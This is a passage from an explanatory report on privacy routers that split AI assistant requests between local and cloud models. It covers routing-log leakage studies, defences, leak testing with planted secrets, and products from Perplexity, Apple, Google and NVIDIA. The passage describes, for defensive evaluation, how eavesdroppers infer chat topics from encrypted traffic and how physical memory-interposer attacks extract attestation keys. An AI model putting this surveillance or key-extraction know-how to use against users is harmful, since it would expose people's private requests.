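To find out how much such records reveal in practice, Chen ran three routers, none of them a privacy router, on 1.7 million real requests from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Two of them, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, are cost routers, which choose between a strong and a weak model. Chen set the threshold for each so that half of the non-sensitive requests reached the strong model. The third, a domain router, labels each request by subject.

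Sensitive requests differ from others in length, and many logs include token counts, so a plain comparison would partly measure length. Chen therefore divided each category into ten groups by length and compared each group with non-sensitive requests of similar length. The gap is

gap = p − Σ w_k q_k

where p is the share of the category that reached the strong model, w_k is the share of the category in length group k, and q_k is the share of non-sensitive requests in that group that reached the strong model. With RouteLLM, 19% of medical requests reached the strong model, compared with 52% of non-sensitive requests of similar length, a gap of 33 percentage points.

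| Category | Gap with RouteLLM | Gap with notdiamond-0001 | Status of the RouteLLM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −33 | −15 | Exploratory |
| Harassment | −32 | −28 | Pre-registered, prediction met |
| Self-harm | −24 | −10 | Pre-registered, prediction met |
| Sexual | +10 | −5 | Secondary |
| Violence | +7 | −5 | Secondary |

Chen pre-registered the study, fixing the tests and thresholds in advance, but 61% of the harassment requests in the test files repeated prompts from files Chen had already explored. On new prompts, the gaps for harassment and self-harm were both 19 points. Chen calculated these figures afterwards but considers them more reliable.

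Removing repeated prompts reduced the medical gap only to 31 points, and the gap passed a test that Chen had pre-registered. However, the language model that labelled requests as medical failed a separate check. Only 70% of its medical labels matched the reference labels, and Chen had required 85%. The reference labels came from Claude, not a person. Chen therefore treats every medical result as exploratory.

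Chen next tested whether a user's first 20 routing decisions could distinguish frequent medical askers, who made at least a fifth of their requests about medical matters, from users who made no medical requests. The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If an attacker gives every user a suspicion score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen frequent medical asker scores higher than a randomly chosen user with no medical requests, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

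With RouteLLM, the number of requests sent to the strong model gave an AUC of 0.71, below the success threshold of 0.75 that Chen had set. With notdiamond-0001 the AUC was 0.66, and message length alone gave 0.54. The domain router reached 0.92, which is probably too high because its labels helped select the messages that the labelling model read.

An AUC of 0.71 is too low to justify accusing anyone. Suppose 60 of 1,000 employees are frequent medical askers, and an employer is willing to wrongly flag 10% of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the employer would flag about 18 of the 60, along with 94 other people. With an AUC of 0.92, it would flag about 46 of the 60 and the same number of others. In both cases, most of the people flagged would not be frequent medical askers, though that might not protect them.

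Chen estimated that the AUC for RouteLLM would have been 0.83 if users had differed only in how often they asked about medical matters. The actual result was lower, probably because users also differ in how they write and what else they ask for. These differences also weaken the 84-fold figure for Maria.

Hiding the itemised log would help very little. On a slightly different split of the users, the total number of strong-model requests gave an AUC of 0.72, and the full log gave 0.74. A finance department that receives only each person's total therefore has most of the same information.

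### What carries over to a privacy router

Neither the 31-point gap nor its direction carries over to a privacy router. RouteLLM sent medical requests to the weak model and sexual ones to the strong model as a side effect of predicting quality. A privacy router deliberately sends all sensitive requests to the same place, so its records should reveal more. The domain router is the closest comparison because its decision also depends directly on the subject.

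However, a privacy router's record is less specific than a domain router's "health" label, which identifies the subject. A request marked "local" could involve an illness, a password or a pupil's secret. This advantage disappears if the router also logs which rule kept the request local.

Chen's findings about the logs apply to any router whose requests pass through such a gateway.

### Making the routes look alike

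Chen tested several defences with RouteLLM on the medical requests. In the table, "benefit kept" is the router's own estimate of how much its choices still improve on random ones:

| Defence | Medical gap, in points | AUC from the count of 20 requests | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Equal rates per category, perfect labels | 0 | 0.60 | 99% |
| Equal rates per category, cheap classifier | 15 | 0.65 | 99% |
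| One route per conversation | 32 | 0.69 | 81% |
| One model per user | 20 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Loose budget per user | 13 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Exact budget per user | 5 | 0.50 | 23% |

Equal rates worked best. The system sets a separate threshold for each category so that, at any given length, the same share of medical and other requests reaches the strong model. On RouterBench, a set of prompts with known answers and prices, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and cut costs by 2% to 4%. However, the method needs accurate labels, and categories can't share a threshold. When Chen put all the sensitive categories in one group, the sexual and harassment requests partly cancelled out, and the self-harm gap fell only from 24 points to 22.

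Fixing the route for a whole conversation barely reduced what the route revealed, because the first message still determines the route. A loose budget lets a user's count of strong-model requests differ slightly from half the total. With a slack of one request, 60.5% of users who often asked medical questions were at the lower limit after 20 requests, compared with 34.4% of users who asked none, so the count still helped distinguish the two groups.

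An exact budget forces every second request to take the opposite route from the one before it. After 20 requests, every user has ten on each route, so the count gives an AUC of 0.50. But the router still chooses the route for odd-numbered requests. When Chen used only those ten decisions from the log, the AUC rose to 0.73.

Chen pre-registered a combination of the lightweight classifier and a loose budget as the main defence, but it failed all four of its criteria. The "benefit kept" column should also be read with caution. RouteLLM did 1.3 points worse than random routing on RouterBench, so its own estimate is weak evidence of how much quality users would lose.

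These defences are far more dangerous in a privacy router. If an exact budget kept Maria's first request local, it would send her second to the cloud even if it mentioned chemotherapy. The only safe change is to keep more harmless requests local. If the router in the 10,000-request example kept 47.5% of harmless requests local instead of 10%, a request recorded as "local" would have an 18% chance of being sensitive instead of 51%. But the weaker model would answer 4,275 harmless requests instead of 900.

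It is easier not to create the record. If the local model runs on Maria's laptop, her local requests don't need to pass through the school's gateway, and only the cloud calls appear in the gateway's log. The router can keep its own record on the laptop and delete it after a few days. If the school needs a central log for billing, it can store monthly totals by department and delete the individual entries. Chen also recommends a limit on how long gateways keep such records by default.

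### Randomising the local-or-cloud choice

*AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) treats the routing choice as a single bit of private data and adds randomness to it. The paper proves that a fixed rule can't satisfy differential privacy. If adding the word "chemotherapy" moves a request from the cloud to the device, the probability of routing to the device rises from 0 to 1. Differential privacy allows that probability to grow by at most a factor of e^ε, which rules out any increase from 0.

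AVEC instead applies randomised response, which *PRISM* uses for private details, to the two possible choices. It reports the true one with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). An observer's advantage is the chance of seeing "local" when it is true minus the chance of seeing it when it is false. It is at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

With ε = 1, the report is true 73% of the time and the advantage is 46 percentage points. With ε = 0.1, these fall to 52.5% and 5 points. But the budgets for separate requests add up, so 20 requests at ε = 0.1 have a total budget of 2, which raises the limit on the advantage to 76 points.

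Randomising only the log entry protects the routing choice from someone who reads the log, but not from the gateway or the provider, which can tell whether a request arrived. Hiding the choice from them would require randomising the route itself. At ε = 1, 27% of the requests meant to stay local would then go to the cloud. AVEC adds noise to the sensitive details it detects before sending a request, so the harm from these misrouted requests would depend on how well it detects those details.

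Gaikwad tested AVEC only in simulation, with 100 invented users sending ten queries each and no real language models. About two-thirds of the queries still went to the cloud in the stricter privacy setting. The simulation measured cost and delay, but not how well an observer could guess the true routing choices.

### Listening on the network

An eavesdropper on the school's Wi-Fi or at its internet provider can learn something about a chat service's reply without seeing any log. Chat services usually stream a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption adds a constant length to each piece, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces form a pattern that depends on the words in the reply.

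In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to guess what people were asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent each one 100 times to 28 cloud models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained a classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of such conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic.

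That projection goes well beyond the data. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as test cases, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.6 per 10,000 (by the 3/n rule). At that rate, the eavesdropper would catch about one real conversation for every 13 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, warns that limited data constrains the estimates. The experiment does show convincingly that encrypted traffic carries information about the topic.

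The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default, but an application can turn it off to save bandwidth.

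Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice, although the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Microsoft can be right despite the small drop, because when the topic is rare, a slightly lower score can mean much lower precision, the share of flagged conversations that are actually about the topic. Before the fixes, three models on which the classifier scored between 91% and 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations.

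McDonald and Bar Or tested two other remedies on GPT-4o mini. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but this typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Traffic can also reveal the route. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models that they ran themselves. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the encrypted replies, it also sorted requests into six kinds, such as coding and summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The classifier had examples from every candidate model, which a real eavesdropper might not have. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 lowered its accuracy only from 98.5% to 92%.

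A privacy router can avoid much of this by asking the cloud model for the whole reply at once. Maria loses little by waiting, because the local model has to finish the letter before she sees it anyway. The eavesdropper can still observe the reply's total size and how long it took, unless the request never leaves her laptop and so produces no traffic.

### A router that reads every request

A hosted router receives Maria's original text even if it then chooses the local model. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* proposes PPRoute, a system that avoids this with secure multi-party computation.

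The user's software splits each number that represents the request into random-looking shares that add up to the original. Each party holds one share and can't recover the number from it. The parties can add shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, so functions that need many multiplications are very slow to compute. The slowest is softmax, which language models use to decide how much weight each word gets.

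PPRoute replaces softmax with a simpler function and retrains the router's text encoder to give similar results. In the paper's tests, this change alone cut the encoder's running time from 189 seconds to about 8. PPRoute also compares all the candidate models at once instead of sorting them step by step. Choosing a model took 8 to 10 seconds in total, compared with 183 to 199 seconds for a direct encrypted version. The routed system's best accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

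Eight seconds is still a long wait before an answer begins. In the *PRISM* tests, GPT-4o and Qwen3 took about five seconds on average to give a complete answer. PPRoute's encoder is a version of MiniLM, the small model that Rampart uses to check a message in a browser in about four milliseconds, so running the router on the device would be much faster. But its maker would have to be willing to give users a copy, so the encryption is useful mainly when the maker wants to keep the router secret too.

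PPRoute protects the request only while the router is choosing a model. The chosen model still receives the text, and Chen notes that the method doesn't address what a gateway later records about the choice.

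## Checking a finished system and the products on sale

Parts that pass their own tests can still leak private data when they run together. For example, a rewriter may remove every private detail from Maria's request while the program sends a crash report that contains the original. An end-to-end test finds such leaks without examining the parts. The tester puts invented secrets on a device, uses the product normally, and searches for those secrets in everything that leaves the device.

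### Planting the secrets

Each planted value should be unique and appear in only one place. If the mailbox contains one invented patient number and the health folder another, a leaked number shows where it came from. The values also have to look real. A detector is right to ignore a card number that fails the Luhn check, so planting one proves nothing. On a test laptop set up like Maria's, the tester might plant the following:

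| Place | Planted detail | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's letter in the mailbox | Patient number and chemotherapy dates | The number in any format, and phrases such as "cancer treatment" or "the day unit" |
| File in the health folder | An invented consultant's name | The full name, the surname and the initials |
| Agent's memory | A pupil's eating disorder | Any mention of a pupil with a health problem |
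| Calendar, notes and staff list | An invented colleague's age, job and town, one in each place | All three in the traffic from one session |
| Typed request | Staff number | The digits with spaces, in words or split between messages |

An exact text search would miss many of these. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) studies agents that operate apps by sending screenshots to a cloud model. A private value can appear in the screenshots in fragments or change form between turns, and a filter that masks exact matches then misses it or treats it as a new item. The paper's system raised a score for recognising changed forms of the same item from 0.04 to 0.81. The tester therefore needs to extract the text from outgoing images and join the fragments before searching.

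A tester has to read the traffic to find paraphrased secrets, and *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) describes a suitable way to do this with models. An agent carries out tasks based on synthetic profiles. A second model sees the record of the agent's tool calls and guesses the person's attributes, and a third compares the guesses with the truth. A tester can do the same with captured traffic, and can safely use a strong cloud model because the secrets are invented. The tester should also show the guessing model traffic from a run without the secrets, since it might correctly guess from the job alone that a school nurse is a woman.

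Some tasks should depend on the planted details, because otherwise a product that blocked everything would get a perfect score. *ReCoPII* (2026), which builds test data for detectors, marks some details for masking and others for keeping, and counts an error when a detector flags a detail that should be kept. For instance, the head teacher's address has to reach the email tool.

### Capturing everything that leaves

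Encryption hides outgoing text from the tester. The usual solution is a proxy, a program that sits between the laptop and the internet. The tester installs the proxy's certificate on the laptop so the proxy can decrypt each message, record it and encrypt it again. Some apps accept only their maker's certificates and won't connect through the proxy. The tester then needs a special version of the app from the vendor, because the sizes and destinations of encrypted messages can't rule out a leak.

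Before the first task, the tester should send one planted value on purpose and check that the search finds it. Otherwise a result of "no leaks" may mean only that the proxy recorded nothing.

The capture has to include calls to the cloud model, web searches, embedding calls, synchronisation and error reports. It should also include any traces the product exports, which are the step-by-step records that engineers use to find out why an agent failed. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) tests whether such exports identify the customer in the task and whether they are still good enough to diagnose the failure. A tester can trigger an export by making a task fail and reporting the failure to the vendor through the product.

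The proxy can't follow text beyond the first outside server. Canary tokens like the ones Moore planted help a little, but only if somebody later uses them.

### Offline, overloaded and newly updated

A product may work correctly until one of its parts fails, so the tester should cause failures deliberately. One way is to disconnect the laptop halfway through a task and reconnect it an hour later. Queued requests may then go out without being checked again, even if the owner tightened the policy in the meantime.

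Another test is to fill the laptop's memory until the local model can't load, or to stop the detector while a request is in progress. The request should stay on the device in both cases. A separate test should use a very long file with a planted value near the end, because a detector may read only the beginning.

Updates can change the detector, reset the owner's settings or add a new destination for data. The tester should keep a smaller set of tasks and repeat it after every update to the app, the local model or the operating system. A cloud model can change without any update on the device, so it also makes sense to repeat the set every month.

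### The rule of three

Suppose the tester runs 300 tasks and finds no leak. Let p be the true chance of a leak in each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 3/n rule from the earlier tests, usually called the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a product that leaked 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At that rate, an office that sends 200 requests a day would have about two leaks a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

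The upper limit on the true leak rate rises to about 1.6% if one of 300 trials leaks, and to about 2.1% if two do.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the tester sends Maria's letter 300 times with a different name each time, they learn a lot about how the system handles names in that letter and almost nothing about how it handles scanned forms or messages in Turkish. Varied tasks help more than extra repetitions. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

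### Figures to ask a vendor for

A buyer should ask for the number of leaks per request and the share of people who had at least one leak. At a leak rate of 0.1% per request, someone who makes 1,000 requests a year has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year if leaks are independent, and a lower chance if they cluster.

Vendors may prefer to advertise a relative improvement. Yuan and Li report that their system leaked 34% to 83% less than the closest earlier one. This is a reasonable way to compare research systems, but a buyer can't tell from it how much still leaks. An 83% cut leaves 1.7 leaks per 100 requests if there were 10 before, and 17 if there were 100.

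Quality needs two baselines, the cloud model with the full text and the local model alone. With invented scores of 80 for the cloud, 70 for the local model and 76 for the product, the product recovers 60% of the difference:

(76 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.6

A product that scores below 70 is worse than sending nothing. Huang and colleagues found that PAPILLON, on average, did worse than that baseline with a Llama model. Protection doesn't always lower quality, though. On 30 Android tasks that required the agent to refer to a private value, Yuan and Li gave the cloud model a stand-in that the device could replace with the real value. This raised the number of tasks completed from 8 to 17 in one set-up and from 7 to 20 in another. The samples are small, so a result of 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

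The third thing to ask for is a result on the buyer's own data, because recall can fall sharply on unfamiliar text. *pii-master-ner-m 0.3.1*, which describes a detector that anyone can download, reports recall of 0.914 on text from the collection the detector was built for and 0.385 on text from another. The detector still found email addresses easily, but its recall for names and addresses fell to about 0.30. Most of those errors were wrong boundaries, so the drop overstates how much would leak in full. The share it caught by document, a more lenient measure, fell only from 0.998 to 0.870.

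Examples from another dataset are no substitute for the buyer's own. In *ReCoPII*, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for detecting details that needed masking fell from 60.7 with no worked examples to 51.2 with three from a different dataset.

If a vendor won't provide such results, it should at least let the buyer run the planted test during a trial period.

### Perplexity Hybrid Compute: what the company has said

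Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Hybrid Compute on 1 September 2026 as part of its agent, Computer. A cloud model plans each task and does the web research. When a step involves private files, the planner hands it to a subagent, a local model on the user's Mac. A classifier called the Privacy Gate also runs on the Mac. According to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), it checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before anything reaches the cloud.

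Accounts differ on what happens to a flagged part of a task. MacTech says the user decides where it runs. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* lists four possible actions: process the step locally, mask the details, refuse, or ask for consent. Passwords, payment cards and government IDs get the strictest treatment. Perplexity's website, quoted in Hall's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, says the Mac swaps names, addresses and account numbers for stand-ins and restores the originals in the reply. These accounts are compatible if the action depends on the type of detail.

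Before a task begins, users can also review the files that the system proposes to keep local, as Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reports. That gives them a chance to catch a file the classifier missed. Business customers can set one policy for the whole organisation and see a record of what leaves each device.

Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac engineering, told reporters that the part of a task delegated to the Mac runs entirely there and that "None of those tokens go to the cloud." But if the cloud part of the task depends on the Mac's work, the planner must receive some result from it. In one of the company's demonstrations, a local model read a lawyer's privileged files while a cloud agent searched public case law. Nuñez reports that, by the company's account, the Mac sent out only anonymised legal questions. Those questions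 are free text based on the files, and an unusual set of facts could identify a case without naming anyone.

Perplexity also sells a version that works in the opposite order. On NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, tasks start on the user's own hardware and go to the cloud only with permission. That order is safer for a request like Maria's, where the private details are in the first message.

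### Perplexity Hybrid Compute: what has been measured

Perplexity has published the classifier, *pplx-pii-masking*, so it is easier to check than the whole product. The model has about 600 million parameters and nine categories of personal data. Eight are the same as in OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and the ninth is "other". No category is specifically for occupations, ages or illnesses.

Perplexity's own scores for the Mac version of its classifier are much lower than the launch coverage might suggest. *pplx-pii-masking-MLX* reports a recall of 75% and a precision of 41%, counted by character, on the company's benchmark of 13,479 documents. The classifier missed a quarter of the private characters, and 59% of the characters it marked were not private according to the benchmark's labels. Its F1 score was 53% on this benchmark and 95% on the AI4Privacy data. The full version scored almost the same,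 so compressing the model for the Mac did not cause the low scores.

If 75% were also the chance of catching each identifier, the gate would catch all three of Maria's only 42% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, since her message is short and clear and the app may add other checks. The low precision could matter just as much, because users who are asked about many harmless phrases learn to click "share".

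The notes for a server version of Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* also warn that, unless the developer splits long texts first, the software ignores everything after 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, and returns a result that looks normal. The second warning concerns the overall sensitivity score that the model gives each conversation. Text full of personal data scored only about 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mac app may handle both problems properly. A tester can check for the first by planting a number on the last page of a long document.

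As of early December 2026, neither Perplexity nor anyone else appears to have published quality figures or a leak rate for the whole product. When Engadget asked how the results compare with those of an all-cloud system, Staff replied that the all-cloud output would almost always be better.

A buyer should therefore run the planted test and include a task that starts on an iPhone. The gate runs on the Mac, but the planner that receives the task is in the cloud, so the test should check whether anything filters the words typed on the phone. The buyer should also record which local model the test used. Most launch reports list Gemma 4 E4B and two versions of Qwen3.6 35B, but the page Hall quotes offers a version of Qwen 3.8 27B.

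In Maria's case, the gate would probably replace her name and numbers. The planner would still receive the information that a 43-year-old school nurse needs chemotherapy, unless "other" covers those details or she chooses to keep the task local.

### Attested cloud as a third destination

A router can also send Maria's letter to an attested cloud. The model there can be much larger than one on a laptop, and it can read the full text, so nothing has to be redacted or restored. Her privacy then depends on the cloud hardware and software keeping the text from everyone, including the company that runs them.

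Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device. Apple says it doesn't store the data it processes there and can't access it. The security design, published in 2024, is meant to let the device check part of that claim before it sends anything.

When one of the servers starts up, its hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software being loaded. The server signs a statement containing the fingerprint and an encryption key. The user's device checks the signature, then checks that the fingerprint is in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove them without being detected. The device encrypts the request only after both checks pass, and only servers that passed them can read it. An outside company relays the request to hide the user's internet address, and the system that assigns requests to servers doesn't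 receive the sender's identity.

Researchers can compare the log with the software. Apple publishes the software images that run on its production servers, along with tools for running them on a Mac and the source code of some important parts. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. If Apple added code that recorded prompts, devices would refuse to use the new version unless Apple listed it in the log. Once it was listed, somebody could find the code.

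Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, says it combines Google's most capable Gemini models in the cloud with the privacy assurance people expect from on-device processing. It runs on Google's own AI chips, and the user's device checks the servers' identity and software before connecting.

The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's design before the launch and found that an attacker could sometimes use timing to work out which user had sent a request. Google considered this risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of user data being exposed, unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on that review and Google's technical description, whereas Apple had given them software they could run themselves.

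### What remains trusted

Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe. A published program can contain an unnoticed flaw, and the device will still accept the program because its fingerprint matches. The user also has to trust the maker of the phone or laptop, whose software does the checking, and the maker of the chips that sign the statements. Apple supplies both for its own service, but Google's service also relies on chips from AMD.

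Published attacks show that someone with physical access can break some of this hardware. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors designed to protect data from the machine's owner. It used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, to observe the encrypted data passing through. With such a key, an attacker can forge a statement that a server is running approved software. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, used a $50 device on an older type of memory.

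Neither attack works over the internet. An attacker needs to get into the data centre, open a server and control its software. Intel and AMD don't require their products to resist physical attacks of this kind. Attestation is therefore strong protection against a remote hacker or a curious employee, but weaker against an operator determined to cheat or a government that can compel the operator.

The results apply more directly to Google's service, which uses AMD's memory protection for some of its processors, than to Apple's, which runs on Apple's own chips. Apple's design also limits what an attacker could gain from one compromised server. The system that assigns requests doesn't know who sent them, so the attacker would get some people's requests but couldn't easily get Maria's.

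### Which model receives the request

Since December 2024, Siri has been able to send questions to ChatGPT instead of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's guarantees about its own servers don't cover OpenAI's. The device asks for permission first unless the user has turned off the prompt.

The arrangement with Google is different because Google would supply the technology but not operate the service that receives Maria's text. Apple and Google said in a joint statement in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models, and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute. A router's policy should name the service that processes a request as well as the model, because the same model can run in places with very different protection.

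### NVIDIA's router for agents

NVIDIA's privacy router is closer to a component than a finished assistant. It is part of OpenShell, whose code is public, so someone with the necessary skills can read it, restrict the network connections and repeat the planted test whenever the software changes. The same is true of the agent built with Microsoft's Foundry Local, and its fixed envelope makes it even easier to see what may leave. But the owner has to write a good policy and find a detector that can apply it, and reading the code isn't enough to tell how often that combination leaks. Most individuals will find Perplexity's product much easier to use, while an organisation with its own engineers may prefer something it can inspect.

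### Contracts

A contract usually protects everything else a router sends to the cloud. Zero data retention is worth having, even though the provider still reads each prompt. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because the company had no stored text to preserve.

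But the promise has exceptions, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, and the customer can't check from outside whether the provider keeps it. A buyer should also check that the contract covers every company that handles the text, including the planner's operator, the search service and whoever stores the logs. Buyers should also distinguish promises about training from promises about storage. Perplexity says that business contracts can include zero data retention. A spokesperson told Nuñez that the company doesn't use customers' data for post-training, the later stages of training a model, but that doesn't establish how long it stores an individual subscriber's prompts.

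A school that can't keep health data on the device would want both a contract and attestation. A contract lets the school claim damages after a breach, but damages don't restore Maria's privacy once a colleague has read her letter. Attestation can stop the device from sending the letter to a server running the wrong software, but it gives the school no compensation if the hardware fails.

| Product | What leaves the device | Who decides | What a buyer can verify |
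|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Hybrid Compute | The task with detected details replaced, results from the Mac, and anything the user agrees to share | The cloud planner divides the task; the gate flags details; the user or the organisation's policy settles what to share | The published classifier and its scores, and outgoing traffic if the app allows a proxy |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | An encrypted request with whatever details it needs | Apple's software on the device | The server software, through the public log and published images, but not the physical hardware |
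| Google Private AI Compute | An encrypted request with whatever details it needs | Google's software on the device | NCC Group's review and Google's technical description; the device checks the servers |
| NVIDIA's router in OpenShell | Requests that the policy allows | The owner, by writing the policy | The code and all outgoing traffic |
| Ordinary cloud model with zero data retention | The full prompt, in a form the provider can read | The customer, by choosing to send it | The contract's terms, but not whether the provider deletes the text |
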